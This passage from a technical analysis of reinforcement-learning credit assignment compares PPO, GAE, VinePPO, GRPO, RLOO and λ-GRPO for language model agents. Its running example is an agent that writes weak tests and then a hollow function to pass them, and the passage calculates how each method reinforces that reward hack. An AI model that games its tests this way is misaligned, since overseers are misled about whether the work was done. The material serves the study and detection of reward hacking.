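$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which no longer depends on length. With $\alpha = 1.5$ the first token keeps 51% of the final error, even in a very long response.

That value of $\alpha$ comes from Hou and colleagues, who trained agents on episodes of up to 128,000 tokens. *VAPO* used $\alpha = 0.05$, which leaves the first token with about two billionths of the final error. With length-adaptive $\lambda$, the reach for a 10,000-token response grew from 20 tokens to 500, and *VAPO*'s AIME score rose from 45 to 60. The improvement can't have come from crediting the start of the response, because almost none of the final reward reached it. *VAPO* also removed the other remedies one at a time, and its score fell to 33 without decoupled GAE and to 11 without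 critic pretraining.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) got its best results with $\alpha = 0.4$. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but did worse and worse on held-out ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ avoided that decline but learned more slowly. *Le Critique* (2026) tried $\lambda = 0.999888$, chosen so that the first of 8,192 tokens keeps about 40% of the final signal. This beat $\lambda = 1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles, although the test used only two random seeds and the paper's main experiments kept $\lambda = 1$. The table shows how much of the final error reaches the first token under each setting.

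| Actor's setting | 200 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| λ = 0.999888 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.00001 |
| α = 0.05 | less than 0.00000001 | less than 0.00000001 | less than 0.00000001 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Systems called PPO can differ this much, so any claim that PPO neglects or rewards early moves needs to specify $\lambda$.

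Hou and colleagues skip the computer's outputs when they assign credit in an agent's episode. Their one-step error for the last token of a command compares the critic's prediction there with its prediction at the first token of the next command, so a long test log between the two doesn't make the credit fade any further. The output still affects the credit, because it is part of the critic's input for the later prediction. A command that happens to produce a helpful error message gets extra credit by luck, but this evens out over many episodes.

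A critic can also receive information that the model lacks, such as a reference solution. Wei and colleagues note that this adds no bias to the baseline if the extra information is independent of the model's current action, given the text so far. A reference solution written in advance meets that condition. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent, lists test outcomes and final rewards among the information its critic can use, but these depend on the agent's actions. In the extreme case, if a critic received the final reward and predicted it at every token, every one-step error would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

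### Why delayed rewards are hard to learn from

A critic bootstraps when it learns from its own later predictions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is slow when the reward comes late. In the simplest case, information about the reward moves back one step at a time. The last state's value has to improve before the second-to-last state's value can, and each update corrects only part of the error. *RUDDER* proves that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

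Monte Carlo learning avoids this chain by learning directly from final rewards. But each reward also reflects everything that happened after the action, including many choices unrelated to it. Estimates have to average over all these possible futures, so they are noisy, especially when the delay is long. These arguments concern finite decision processes, whereas a neural critic can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The exponential result therefore shows a risk of bootstrapping but doesn't predict how PPO will behave.

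*RUDDER* proposes moving the reward closer to the actions that earned it. A network learns from completed episodes to predict the final reward from the sequence so far, and each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after each step is zero.

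With a terminal reward, this is close to PPO with $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and $\lambda = 0$ for the actor, and it has the same weakness. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that later states can "explain away" the actions that caused a reward. At turn 50 of the leap-year episode, the text contains the weak tests and the hollow function. A network that detected the hack only then would give that turn all the credit.

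### VinePPO's estimator

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo estimates. It divides a response into reasoning steps. At each boundary between steps, it feeds the text so far back into the current model, samples $K$ continuations, and averages their rewards:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

A step that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the advantage

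$$\hat{A} = \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s),$$

and every token in the step gets that number. For the last step, the actual reward $R$ takes the place of $\hat{V}(s')$. If 3 of 9 continuations succeed from the point before a step and 6 of 9 succeed from the point after it, the step's advantage is 0.33. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy update uses only the original response.

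This estimate is unbiased for any $K$, because each continuation is sampled from the current model and its expected reward is therefore the true value at that point. Averaging more continuations reduces the variance. A step's credit is the difference between two of these estimates, so it is also unbiased, even though with $K = 1$ and a pass-or-fail reward it can only be −1, 0 or 1.

VinePPO's credit for a step can be very noisy in a single episode. Each value estimate is an average over $K$ continuations, with variance $V(1-V)/K$, where $V$ is the true chance of success. With the default $K = 9$ and values near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so a step that raises the chance of success by 0.1 will often get negative credit. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 50 continuations at each boundary. Neighbouring steps also share an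 estimate, so if the average at one boundary is too high by chance, the step before it gets too much credit and the step after it gets too little, by the same amount.

VinePPO runs every continuation to the end of the task, so a step gets the same credit whether its benefit arrives 10 tokens later or 100,000. It could therefore give a setup move full credit without a critic that has learned the move's value, provided the current model exploits the setup often enough that some of the continuations include the exploit.

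Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO beat PPO on two maths benchmarks, but the responses were short. In a 64-turn agent episode, sampling nine continuations from the start of every turn would require about 290 times as much text as the episode itself, if the continuations run to the usual length. Later methods restart from fewer points. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) either chooses these points at random or asks the model to find its own mistake and restarts there.

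### Agents need a snapshot of their environment

In a maths problem, the text is the whole state, so VinePPO can return the model to the same situation by feeding the text back in. However, Zhang notes that re-reading a text can leave a model in a slightly different internal state from the one it had while writing, which adds some noise.

For an agent, feeding the text back in also doesn't restore files or running processes. Zhang makes this point about external environments in general, and applying it to setup moves is an inference. Suppose VinePPO estimated the value of writing the weak tests by feeding in the transcript up to the end of turn 5 and starting the agent on a fresh machine. The transcript would contain the command that wrote the tests, but the test file wouldn't exist. A continuation that wrote a hollow function would have no weak tests to pass, so the estimate would miss the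 benefit of writing them. Running the continuations on the machine as the original episode left it would also fail. The weak tests would then be present even in continuations meant to start before they were written, so comparing before and after wouldn't isolate their effect.

Zhang constructs an example in which text alone isn't enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. A hidden coin flip determines both the state of the environment and the agent's action, the visible text is always the same, and the agent always succeeds. These records are equally consistent with one action being better or worse on average than the other. If one restores the same state before each action and treats the continuations alike, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

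A small experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026) shows that restoring the code alone may not be enough to resume a task. The experiment stopped a coding task partway through, when some of the progress was in a database, and gave a new agent 200,000 tokens to finish. The agent solved the task in 0 of 5 runs from a clean start, 0 of 5 with only the code changes restored, and 4 of 5 with a full snapshot of the machine, including the database. Five runs per condition is very few, and the paper also reports that restoring the whole machine gains little when most of the useful progress is in the code. Restoring only the code changes would keep weak tests saved in the repository but lose a changed database or a running process.

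Several recent systems can take suitable snapshots. *Belayer* (2026), which recovers agents from crashes during training, restores the files, running processes and model's text from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026) forbids background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk, and it saves the disk and the matching text after every turn. *DeltaBox* (2026) takes snapshots while the agent waits for the language model to respond, and can start many copies from one snapshot. These snapshots don't make replay perfect. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which saves even the memory of a running browser, says that its checks don't prove that a restored environment will behave identically, particularly if it depends on outside services.

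Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use such snapshots to assign credit to a coding agent's actions. From each episode they select up to four actions, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those that change files. They restore the environment to the moment before each one, make the model choose a different action, and let it continue to the end. The selected action's advantage is the original reward minus the reward of the alternative:

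$$\hat{A}_t = R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{alternative}}.$$

All other actions keep a GRPO-style shared advantage. Writing weak tests changes a file, so this method could well select it if the model was uncertain at that point.

The method estimates how much better an action is than its alternatives, whereas the usual advantage compares the action with the model's average choice, which includes the action itself. If the alternatives occur in proportion to the model's own probabilities, the expected difference is the true advantage divided by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the original action. For an action the model takes 90% of the time, that is ten times the true advantage. Li and colleagues skip near-certain actions, which limits the exaggeration. They also train only on tasks that gave consistent results in three reruns. Even with at most four restarts per episode, the method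 used 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for GRPO on the same number of training episodes.

PPO's critic doesn't need snapshots, because it learns from episodes that ran without interruption, with every file in place. If weak tests tend to lead to reward, that pattern is in its training data. But the critic's input is normally only the transcript, so it can't account for a change to the environment that doesn't appear there.

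## A worked calculation of the credit for an early move that enables a hack

Suppose the agent in the leap-year example writes weak tests with probability 0.1. After writing them, it writes the hollow function with probability 0.2 and receives a reward of 1. On every other path, it attempts the task honestly and succeeds with probability 0.05. We can use these illustrative numbers to calculate how much credit each method gives the setup move.

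| Path | Share of episodes | Chance of reward | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests, then hollow function | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Weak tests, then honest attempt | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Proper tests, then honest attempt | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The last column sums to 0.069, the value at the start of the episode. The value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 after weak tests and 0.05 after proper tests. The true advantage of the setup move is therefore 0.24 − 0.069 = 0.171, and the true advantage of the exploit move is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. For simplicity, each move counts as one token. A real move has many tokens, whose advantages would add up to these totals.

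### Why the methods agree on average

REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.069 gives every token 0.931 in a successful episode and −0.069 in a failed one. Episodes with weak tests succeed 24% of the time, so the setup move's average credit is

$$0.24 \times 0.931 + 0.76 \times (-0.069) = 0.171,$$

which is exactly its true advantage, even though the method never identifies which move mattered.

Weak tests get positive credit on average because they occur in 35% of successful episodes but only 10% of all episodes. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the policy gradient in terms of this ratio, an action's frequency among successes divided by its overall frequency. For the setup move the ratio is 3.48, and 0.069 × (3.48 − 1) gives 0.171 again. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) proves that GRPO without the standard deviation gives a negative average advantage to an action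 that only adds a risk of failure. It also notes that a flawed action could get a positive advantage and keep becoming more frequent if it appears more often in successes, as weak tests do.

Uniform credit is too high on average, by the same amount, for both the exploit move and an honest attempt from the same point. The exploit move averages 0.931 where its true advantage is 0.76, and the honest attempt averages −0.019 where its true advantage is −0.19. The gap between the two choices is 0.95 with either uniform credit or the true advantages, and only the gap affects the average update, so the excess credit leaves that update unchanged.

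The setup move shows why. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of writing weak tests. The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ is then 0.9 for weak tests and −0.1 for proper tests, and with any baseline $b$ the average update is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.24 - b) \;-\; 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.05 - b) \;=\; 0.09 \times 0.19 \;=\; 0.0171.$$

The baseline cancels out. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that the average update is correct whenever the credit is an unbiased estimate of the action's value minus a baseline that depends only on what came before the action.

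REINFORCE, RLOO, VinePPO and PPO with λ = 1 all meet this condition, whatever PPO's critic predicts, so they all push the setup move equally hard on average. With very large batches and the same step size, a developer's choice among them would make no difference.

### Exceptions to the equality

The equality fails for PPO when λ is below 1 and the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues describe delayed effects with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later. For the setup move, this function is 0.171 at the last delay and zero at all others. With λ = 0.95 and an uninformed critic that predicts 0.069 throughout, a reward 200 tokens away has almost no weight, so the setup move's average credit is only 0.000006.

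An accurate critic avoids this loss because its prediction rises from 0.069 to 0.24 as soon as the weak tests appear. A critic with a consistent error can be worse than an uninformed one. Suppose weak tests have mostly accompanied poor work, so the critic's prediction falls from 0.069 to 0.03 when they appear. The setup move then gets a credit of about −0.039 every time, even in episodes where the hack succeeds. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* warns that such systematic errors can dominate the credit of tokens far from the end. The bias lasts until the critic learns to predict the reward that follows weak tests.

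GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the average credit. In groups of eight, a success in this example gets 2.25 on average and a failure −0.17, so the setup move averages 0.41. That is 2.4 times its true advantage, and the same factor applies to every other choice on this task. The factor depends on the group size and on how the program computes the standard deviation. For large groups, *SPPO* (2026) gives the formulas $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure, where $p$ is the success rate. In this example they give 3.67 and −0.27, and the setup move averages 0.67. *SPPO* also uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and lowers the advantage of a lone success in eight from 2.65 to 2.47.

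This scaling acts like a larger step size on a single task, but across tasks it changes the training objective. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that GRPO's update is equivalent to an RLOO-style update on the reward $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in place of $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.95 at a success rate of 0.069 and 2 at a success rate of 0.5. A hack that adds one percentage point to the success rate therefore counts for about twice as much on the hard task as on a task with a success rate of 0.5.

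Groups of eight weaken this effect. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 93% of the large-group update when the success rate is 50%, but only 54% when it is 5%. The figure is 61% in this example. They also estimate that, on the Big-Math problems, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of gradient weight on extremely easy and extremely hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Removing this division and the division by length did not clearly improve the agent in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025).

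Clipping is the remaining exception. When training reuses a batch with ε = 0.2, successful episodes stop raising the probability of weak tests once it passes 0.12. Failed episodes can still lower it, because their limit is 0.08. Clipping can therefore remove the few large updates that favour the setup move and leave the many small ones against it. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that such differences between tokens don't reflect what each action contributed to the outcome.

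### Credit in a single episode

Methods that assign the same credit on average can assign very different credit in individual episodes. The table compares (a) the first episode in which the agent completes the hack and (b) an episode in which it writes weak tests but then attempts the task honestly and fails. For GRPO and RLOO, the other seven episodes in the group fail unless otherwise noted in the table. The VinePPO row assumes that continuations start from a correct snapshot of the environment.

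| Method | (a) Setup, exploit, reward 1 | (b) Setup, failure, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, group of eight | +2.65 | 0, or −0.38 if one other episode succeeds |
| RLOO, group of eight | +1.00 | 0, or −0.14 if one other episode succeeds |
| PPO, λ = 1, accurate critic | +0.931 | −0.069 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95, uninformed critic | +0.00003 | −0.000002 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95, accurate critic | +0.171 | +0.171 |
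| VinePPO | +0.171 on average | +0.171 on average |

RLOO gives the setup move about 5.4 times its true advantage in the episode where the hack first succeeds. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a shared advantage as a token's own contribution plus "aliased" credit from all other tokens. With a baseline of 0.069, the setup move's advantage of 0.931 is the sum of its own contribution, 0.171, and 0.76 from the exploit. In the failed episode, its advantage of −0.069 is the sum of the same 0.171 and −0.24 from what happened afterwards.

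When λ = 1, an accurate critic gives the setup move the same credit as REINFORCE does. The critic's prediction just before the move is 0.069, which *Le Critique* points out is also the average of RLOO's baseline. The critic changes the credit only for later moves. It gives the exploit 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, so in episode (a) the setup move gets more credit than the exploit.

Intermediate settings give credit between these extremes. With the length-adaptive λ that Hou and colleagues used for agents (α = 1.5), a token near the start receives 51% of an error at the end. If the setup move comes that early and the critic is accurate, its credit is 0.171 + 0.51 × 0.76 = 0.56 in episode (a) and 0.171 − 0.51 × 0.24 = 0.05 in episode (b).

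The absolute sizes in the table are only partly comparable, because programs often rescale advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues, for instance, normalize them across each batch to mean zero and variance one, in both PPO and VinePPO. Comparing the setup move with the exploit in the same episode is more informative. Under uniform credit, the two moves get equal amounts. VinePPO gives the setup move a bit less than a quarter of the exploit's credit on average, as does an accurate critic with λ = 0.95. With an uninformed critic and λ = 0.95, the exploit at the end gets 0.931 and the setup move gets practically nothing.

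### When the agent prepares the hack but does not complete it

About three-quarters of the episodes with weak tests end in failure. When one fails, there is a 61% chance that the other seven episodes in its group of eight all fail too, in which case GRPO and RLOO give the setup move no credit. Otherwise, they penalize it. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes the same penalty for failed reasoning responses that were partly correct.

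VinePPO and an accurate critic with a low λ credit the setup move for what usually follows it, so they reinforce it even in episodes where the agent doesn't use it. In this example, 76% of the setup move's total credit under these methods comes from episodes that earned no reward. A developer who looked for reward hacks only in successful episodes would miss most of the episodes that reinforced the weak tests. Removing the successful hacks from the training batch wouldn't be enough to stop this reinforcement, because VinePPO's continuations could still contain them.

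Remedies that protect useful steps in failed episodes could have a similar effect. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes one for search agents trained with GRPO. It reduces the penalty on a step in a failed episode if that step retrieved any document that successful episodes retrieved for the same question. A coding version might reduce the penalty on steps that failed episodes share with successful ones. If the successful episodes were hacks, this would reduce the penalty for writing the weak tests that enabled them.

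### How noisy the early credit is

Under uniform credit, the setup move gets either 0.931 or −0.069, with an average of 0.171 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The average would be two standard errors above zero after about 25 episodes with weak tests, or about 250 episodes in total, since only a tenth of episodes contain weak tests. Only 15% of groups of eight contain an exploit, and 56% contain no success of any kind.

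VinePPO's estimate is less noisy. With nine continuations before the setup move and nine after it, the standard deviation is about 0.17. The setup move gets positive credit 76% of the time, zero 16% of the time and negative credit 8% of the time. Uniform credit is positive only in the 24% of cases where the episode succeeds. VinePPO's average would reach two standard errors after about four episodes with weak tests, which would take about 40 episodes in total. But sampling nine continuations after the first move in each of those 40 episodes means 360 continuations, so VinePPO may still need more sampling than 250 ordinary episodes.

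VinePPO's credit for the setup move also depends on the continuations finding the exploit. When each continuation from the setup has a 24% chance of success, all nine fail 8.5% of the time. If that chance were 1%, all nine would fail 91% of the time. VinePPO would then usually give the setup move no credit and the exploit almost all of it, even in the episode where the hack first worked. RLOO and GRPO would credit the setup move in that same episode. Over many episodes the averages still agree, because the occasional continuation that succeeds gives the setup move much more credit than its true advantage.

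Smaller effects are harder to detect. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimate that telling a 55% chance of success from a 60% chance takes hundreds of continuations. When they compared the eight responses in a group at the same point, using eight continuations each, the estimated advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign. Sampled credit consistently beat GRPO's uniform credit only with 512 or more continuations. The effect of the weak tests is easier to detect because they more than triple the chance of success.

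In this example, adding thousands of routine tokens between the weak tests and the hollow function would leave the standard deviation of the setup move's credit at 0.43, because the credit still takes the same two values with the same probabilities. The extra tokens would add noise to the update as a whole, and some of it could affect the setup move because the tokens share the model's parameters. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the noise in an update to a random walk, since the update is a sum of one term per token, each multiplied by the same final outcome. Zhang cautions that no universal rule predicts the noise from length alone, because it also depends on the baseline and on how the tokens' gradients vary together.

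Adding more steps that the agent has to get right makes the setup move's credit much harder to detect. *h1* (2025) analyses a chain of steps that earns a reward only if every step is correct. When success is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one step is roughly proportional to the number of samples times the chance of completing the chain. Suppose the hack needs two more moves after the weak tests, each with probability 0.2, and the agent falls back on an honest attempt if it misses one. The hack then occurs in 1 episode in 1,250, and the setup move's advantage falls from 0.171 to 0.007. By the two-standard-error measure, detecting that advantage with uniform credit would take about 46,000 episodes.

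That is almost 200 times as many as before, although the hack is only 25 times rarer. The *h1* formula would give a factor of about 25, but it applies to a chain with no other route to success. Here, honest successes continue at the same rate and add noise unrelated to the hack.

### What irrelevant early tokens receive

Suppose the agent also chooses at the start between two equally good variable names. The choice doesn't affect the rest of the episode, so its true advantage is zero. But in the first exploiting episode, RLOO gives the chosen name +1.00 and GRPO gives it +2.65, the same credit each gives the weak tests.

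These errors average out over many episodes. Episodes with either variable name succeed 6.9% of the time, so the uniform credit for each name averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per episode. After 100 episodes with one name, the standard error of its average credit is 0.025, far below the setup move's average credit of 0.171. But a single batch may contain only one exploit, and then the update raises the probability of the variable name as much as that of the weak tests, if both choices were equally likely beforehand.

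If the agent chooses the name after writing weak tests, either name gets an average uniform credit of 0.171, even though the choice is irrelevant. Because both names get the same credit, the average update favours neither.

VinePPO's credit is still noisy. At the start of the episode, the difference between two estimates, each from nine continuations, has a standard deviation of 0.12 even when the true difference is zero. After weak tests, the standard deviation is 0.20 because success is less predictable there. An accurate critic with a low λ gives an irrelevant token almost no credit at either point.

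### How the credit changes as the hack becomes a habit

The setup move's advantage depends on how often the agent exploits it. If $s$ is the probability of weak tests and $e$ is the probability of the exploit after them, the true advantages are

$$A_{\text{setup}} = 0.95\,e\,(1-s), \qquad A_{\text{exploit}} = 0.95\,(1-e).$$

| Weak tests | Exploit after weak tests | Value at the start | Setup advantage | Exploit advantage |
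|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When the agent rarely exploits weak tests, the exploit gets nearly all the credit. As the exploit becomes habitual, credit shifts to the setup, because writing weak tests now almost guarantees the reward. The average update to the log-odds is $0.95\,e\,s(1-s)$ for the setup and $0.95\,s\,e(1-e)$ for the exploit, so each move is reinforced more strongly as the other becomes more likely.

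The change also makes a single baseline less suitable. Jiang and colleagues show that the extra noise from an imperfect baseline grows with the square of its distance from the best baseline, which is approximately the value of the current state. At the original probabilities, using the single baseline of 0.069 instead of the state's value of 0.24 raises the mean squared credit at the exploit decision by 16%. When the agent writes weak tests 10% of the time and exploits them 90% of the time, the value after weak tests is 0.905 but the baseline is still only 0.14. The mean squared credit is then about eight times what it would be with an accurate critic and λ = 1.

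Once the agent writes weak tests in most episodes, the advantage of writing them falls again, because the baseline already includes the reward they bring. A low advantage for weak tests late in training can therefore mean that the agent has already learned the hack.

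## Measurements of what a shared advantage does to individual tokens

The worked calculation followed one decision at a time, but a real update adds up the contributions of every token in a batch. The same early move can occur in several episodes, with a positive advantage in some and a negative one in others. Mishra and colleagues point out that, within one episode, GRPO gives irrelevant filler the same advantage as the decisive step. But two studies of whole updates found that the net effect on tokens is much less uniform.

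### Episodes that begin with the same tokens

Suppose three of the eight episodes in a group begin with the same text, in which the agent writes the weak tests. One of the three then writes the hollow function and earns a reward of 1, and the other seven episodes in the group fail. GRPO gives the weak tests an advantage of +2.65 in the successful episode and −0.38 in each of the other two episodes that contain them. The gradient of the weak tests' log-probability is the same in all three episodes, so the advantages add up to 1.89, or 0.63 per copy.

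The mean reward of the three episodes gives the same answer. It is 1/3, the group's mean is 1/8, and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantage is

$$\frac{1/3 - 1/8}{0.331} \approx 0.63.$$

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that for any group, GRPO in effect gives the tokens of a shared opening the mean reward of the episodes that share it. GRPO therefore behaves as if it contained a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. The proof assumes a single update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group, so it doesn't cover versions of GRPO that divide by each episode's length.

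This mean is a Monte Carlo value estimate like VinePPO's, except that it uses the other episodes in the group as the continuations. GRPO compares it with the average for the prompt, whereas VinePPO compares its own estimate with the value just before the step. The theorem only regroups the same sum, so it is consistent with uniform credit. If no other episode shares the weak tests, their tokens still get the full advantage of 2.65.

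Sullivan and Koller checked how often real groups overlap by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. With groups of six episodes, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had branching overlap, and with groups of 36, all 1,100 did. These figures overstate how much the effect matters, because two episodes count as overlapping even if they share only their first token. The proportion of tokens inside shared openings is a more useful measure, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

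Long agent episodes probably share less. Two agents can write equally weak tests in different words, and a single difference in the computer's output also ends the overlap. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), a 2025 method that *State2State* (2026) describes, gets around this by looking for environment states that recur across episodes. It compares the actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the usual episode-level advantage:

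$$A = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega A^{\text{step}},$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison. If several agents reached the same state and only some then wrote weak tests, GiGPO could credit that choice separately without sampling any extra continuations.

### Correcting for shared openings

A shared opening can lose probability even when it leads to the best result in the group. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, six episodes earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share their first three tokens. Those three episodes average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the shared tokens get an advantage of −0.22. The update applies this penalty once for each of the three episodes.

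Sullivan and Koller's correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of episodes that share it. (This λ is unrelated to the one in GAE.) In the leap-year group above, it would shift credit from the shared setup to the exploit, by cutting the total push on the weak tests from 1.89 to 0.63 and leaving the hollow function's at 2.65. The repeated counting that they call a flaw is consistent with the policy gradient, because a move that the model makes more often has more effect on the average reward.

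They tested the correction on a small task that resembles a setup move. GPT-2-small, a small, old language model, chose left or right four times to follow a path through a tree. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Over the last 50 of 250 training steps, the model trained with GRPO never took the best path, while the one trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time, averaged over five random seeds. The GRPO-trained model had found the best path early in training but later stopped taking it. λ-GRPO also did better in the other five versions of the task.

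GRPO correctly penalized the first move here. A model that chose at random would average −0.75 after that move and 0.7 after the alternative, so the move's true advantage was negative, and VinePPO or an accurate critic would have penalized it too. A hack could disappear from training in the same way if its setup usually lowered the reward. This doesn't apply to the weak tests in the worked calculation, because an agent that writes them and then attempts the task honestly does no worse than it would have without them.

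Sullivan and Koller trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on real maths problems, both with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks. Switching from GRPO to λ-GRPO raised Qwen's average score from 48.4% to 55.8% without the penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with it. Llama's average rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell slightly with it. Both models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and some benchmarks are small, so I would not put much weight on any single comparison.

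### Tokens that move against their own advantage

Tokens can also affect one another without a shared opening. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the probability of every token in a batch just before and after a GRPO update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction from the advantage. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in successful and failed responses. This "token flipping" appeared in all three models they tested, and it largely disappeared when they trained on successful responses alone.

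The explanation starts from a single small update. Let $g_j$ be the direction in parameter space that makes token $j$ more likely. The update moves the parameters by the sum of all these directions, each multiplied by its token's advantage. The change in token $j$'s log-probability depends on how far that movement points along $g_j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\right),$$

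where $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The term with $A_j$ is the token's own contribution and always has the sign of its advantage. The sum is the coupling with every other token, and if it is large and has the opposite sign, the token flips.

To find out which tokens couple strongly, Cheng and colleagues approximated each gradient by its part in the model's output layer. The coupling then splits into two factors:

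$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle\, \phi_{jk}.$$

The vector $h_j$ is the model's internal representation of the text before token $j$, and $\phi_{jk}$ compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. For two different tokens, $\phi_{jk}$ is usually close to zero. For two copies of the same token, to which the model gave probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, it is

$$\phi_{jk} = (1 - p_j)(1 - p_k).$$

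This is 0.0025 if the model gave each copy a probability of 95%, and 0.49, almost 200 times as much, if it gave each 30%. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model was unsure about, in contexts that it represents similarly. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same factor, $1 - p$, for a token's effect on its own score.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by removing selected tokens from an update and checking whether the removal made another token less likely. It did so 50% of the time when they removed random tokens, as chance would predict, and 75% of the time when they removed identical, low-confidence tokens. For tokens that met only one of these two conditions, the figure was 66% or 43%, depending on the condition. They used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps little more than the sign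 of each gradient.

### What is left after cancellation

The cancellation hypothesis says that when successful and failed responses contain the same token, their opposite advantages largely cancel, and tokens more specific to successes keep their credit. Let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly episode $i$ pushes in some direction $u$, such as the direction that makes weak tests more likely. The net push in that direction is

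$$S_u = \sum_i A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_i A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar{m}_u).$$

Subtracting the average $\bar{m}_u$ doesn't change $S_u$ because the group's advantages sum to zero. Apart from a constant factor, $S_u$ is the covariance between an episode's advantage and whether the episode contains the token or move.

Cheng and colleagues studied only mathematics, so applying this to setup moves is an inference. The table is for a group of eight with one successful hack, under the assumption that every copy of the weak tests pushes equally in the same direction.

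| Episodes that contain the weak tests | Net GRPO credit |
|---|---|
| The success only | +2.65 |
| The success and three failures | +1.51 |
| All eight | 0 |
| Three failures only | −1.13 |

A setup keeps all its credit if it appears only in the successful episode and loses all of it if it appears in every episode. If it appears in the successful episode and some of the others, the net update is 1.51 for the weak tests (the setup) and 2.65 for the hollow function (the exploit). GRPO can therefore favour the exploit over the setup even though both have the same advantage within each episode that contains them.

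This depends on advantages that sum to zero over episodes, which some agent training programs don't guarantee. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common version of GRPO that counts each episode's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the successful hack takes 50 turns and each of the seven failures takes 10. The success gets an advantage of 1.18 and each failure gets −0.85. An early move that occurs once in each of the eight episodes gets a net credit of −4.73, although it doesn't distinguish the success from the failures.

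### Whether the remaining credit goes to useful tokens

Cheng and colleagues tested whether cancellation makes updates more accurate or only smaller. They compared ordinary GRPO with an update that used only the successful responses, starting from the same model and batch. The success-only update mostly reinforced formatting and template tokens, while GRPO put more emphasis on words that express the reasoning, such as nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

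They also estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling 256 continuations from just before each token and 256 from just after it. They used the difference in success rate to estimate how much better the token was than the model's alternatives. In both successful and failed responses, tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher average value than those it had made less likely. The gap widened with larger batches and with more responses per prompt.

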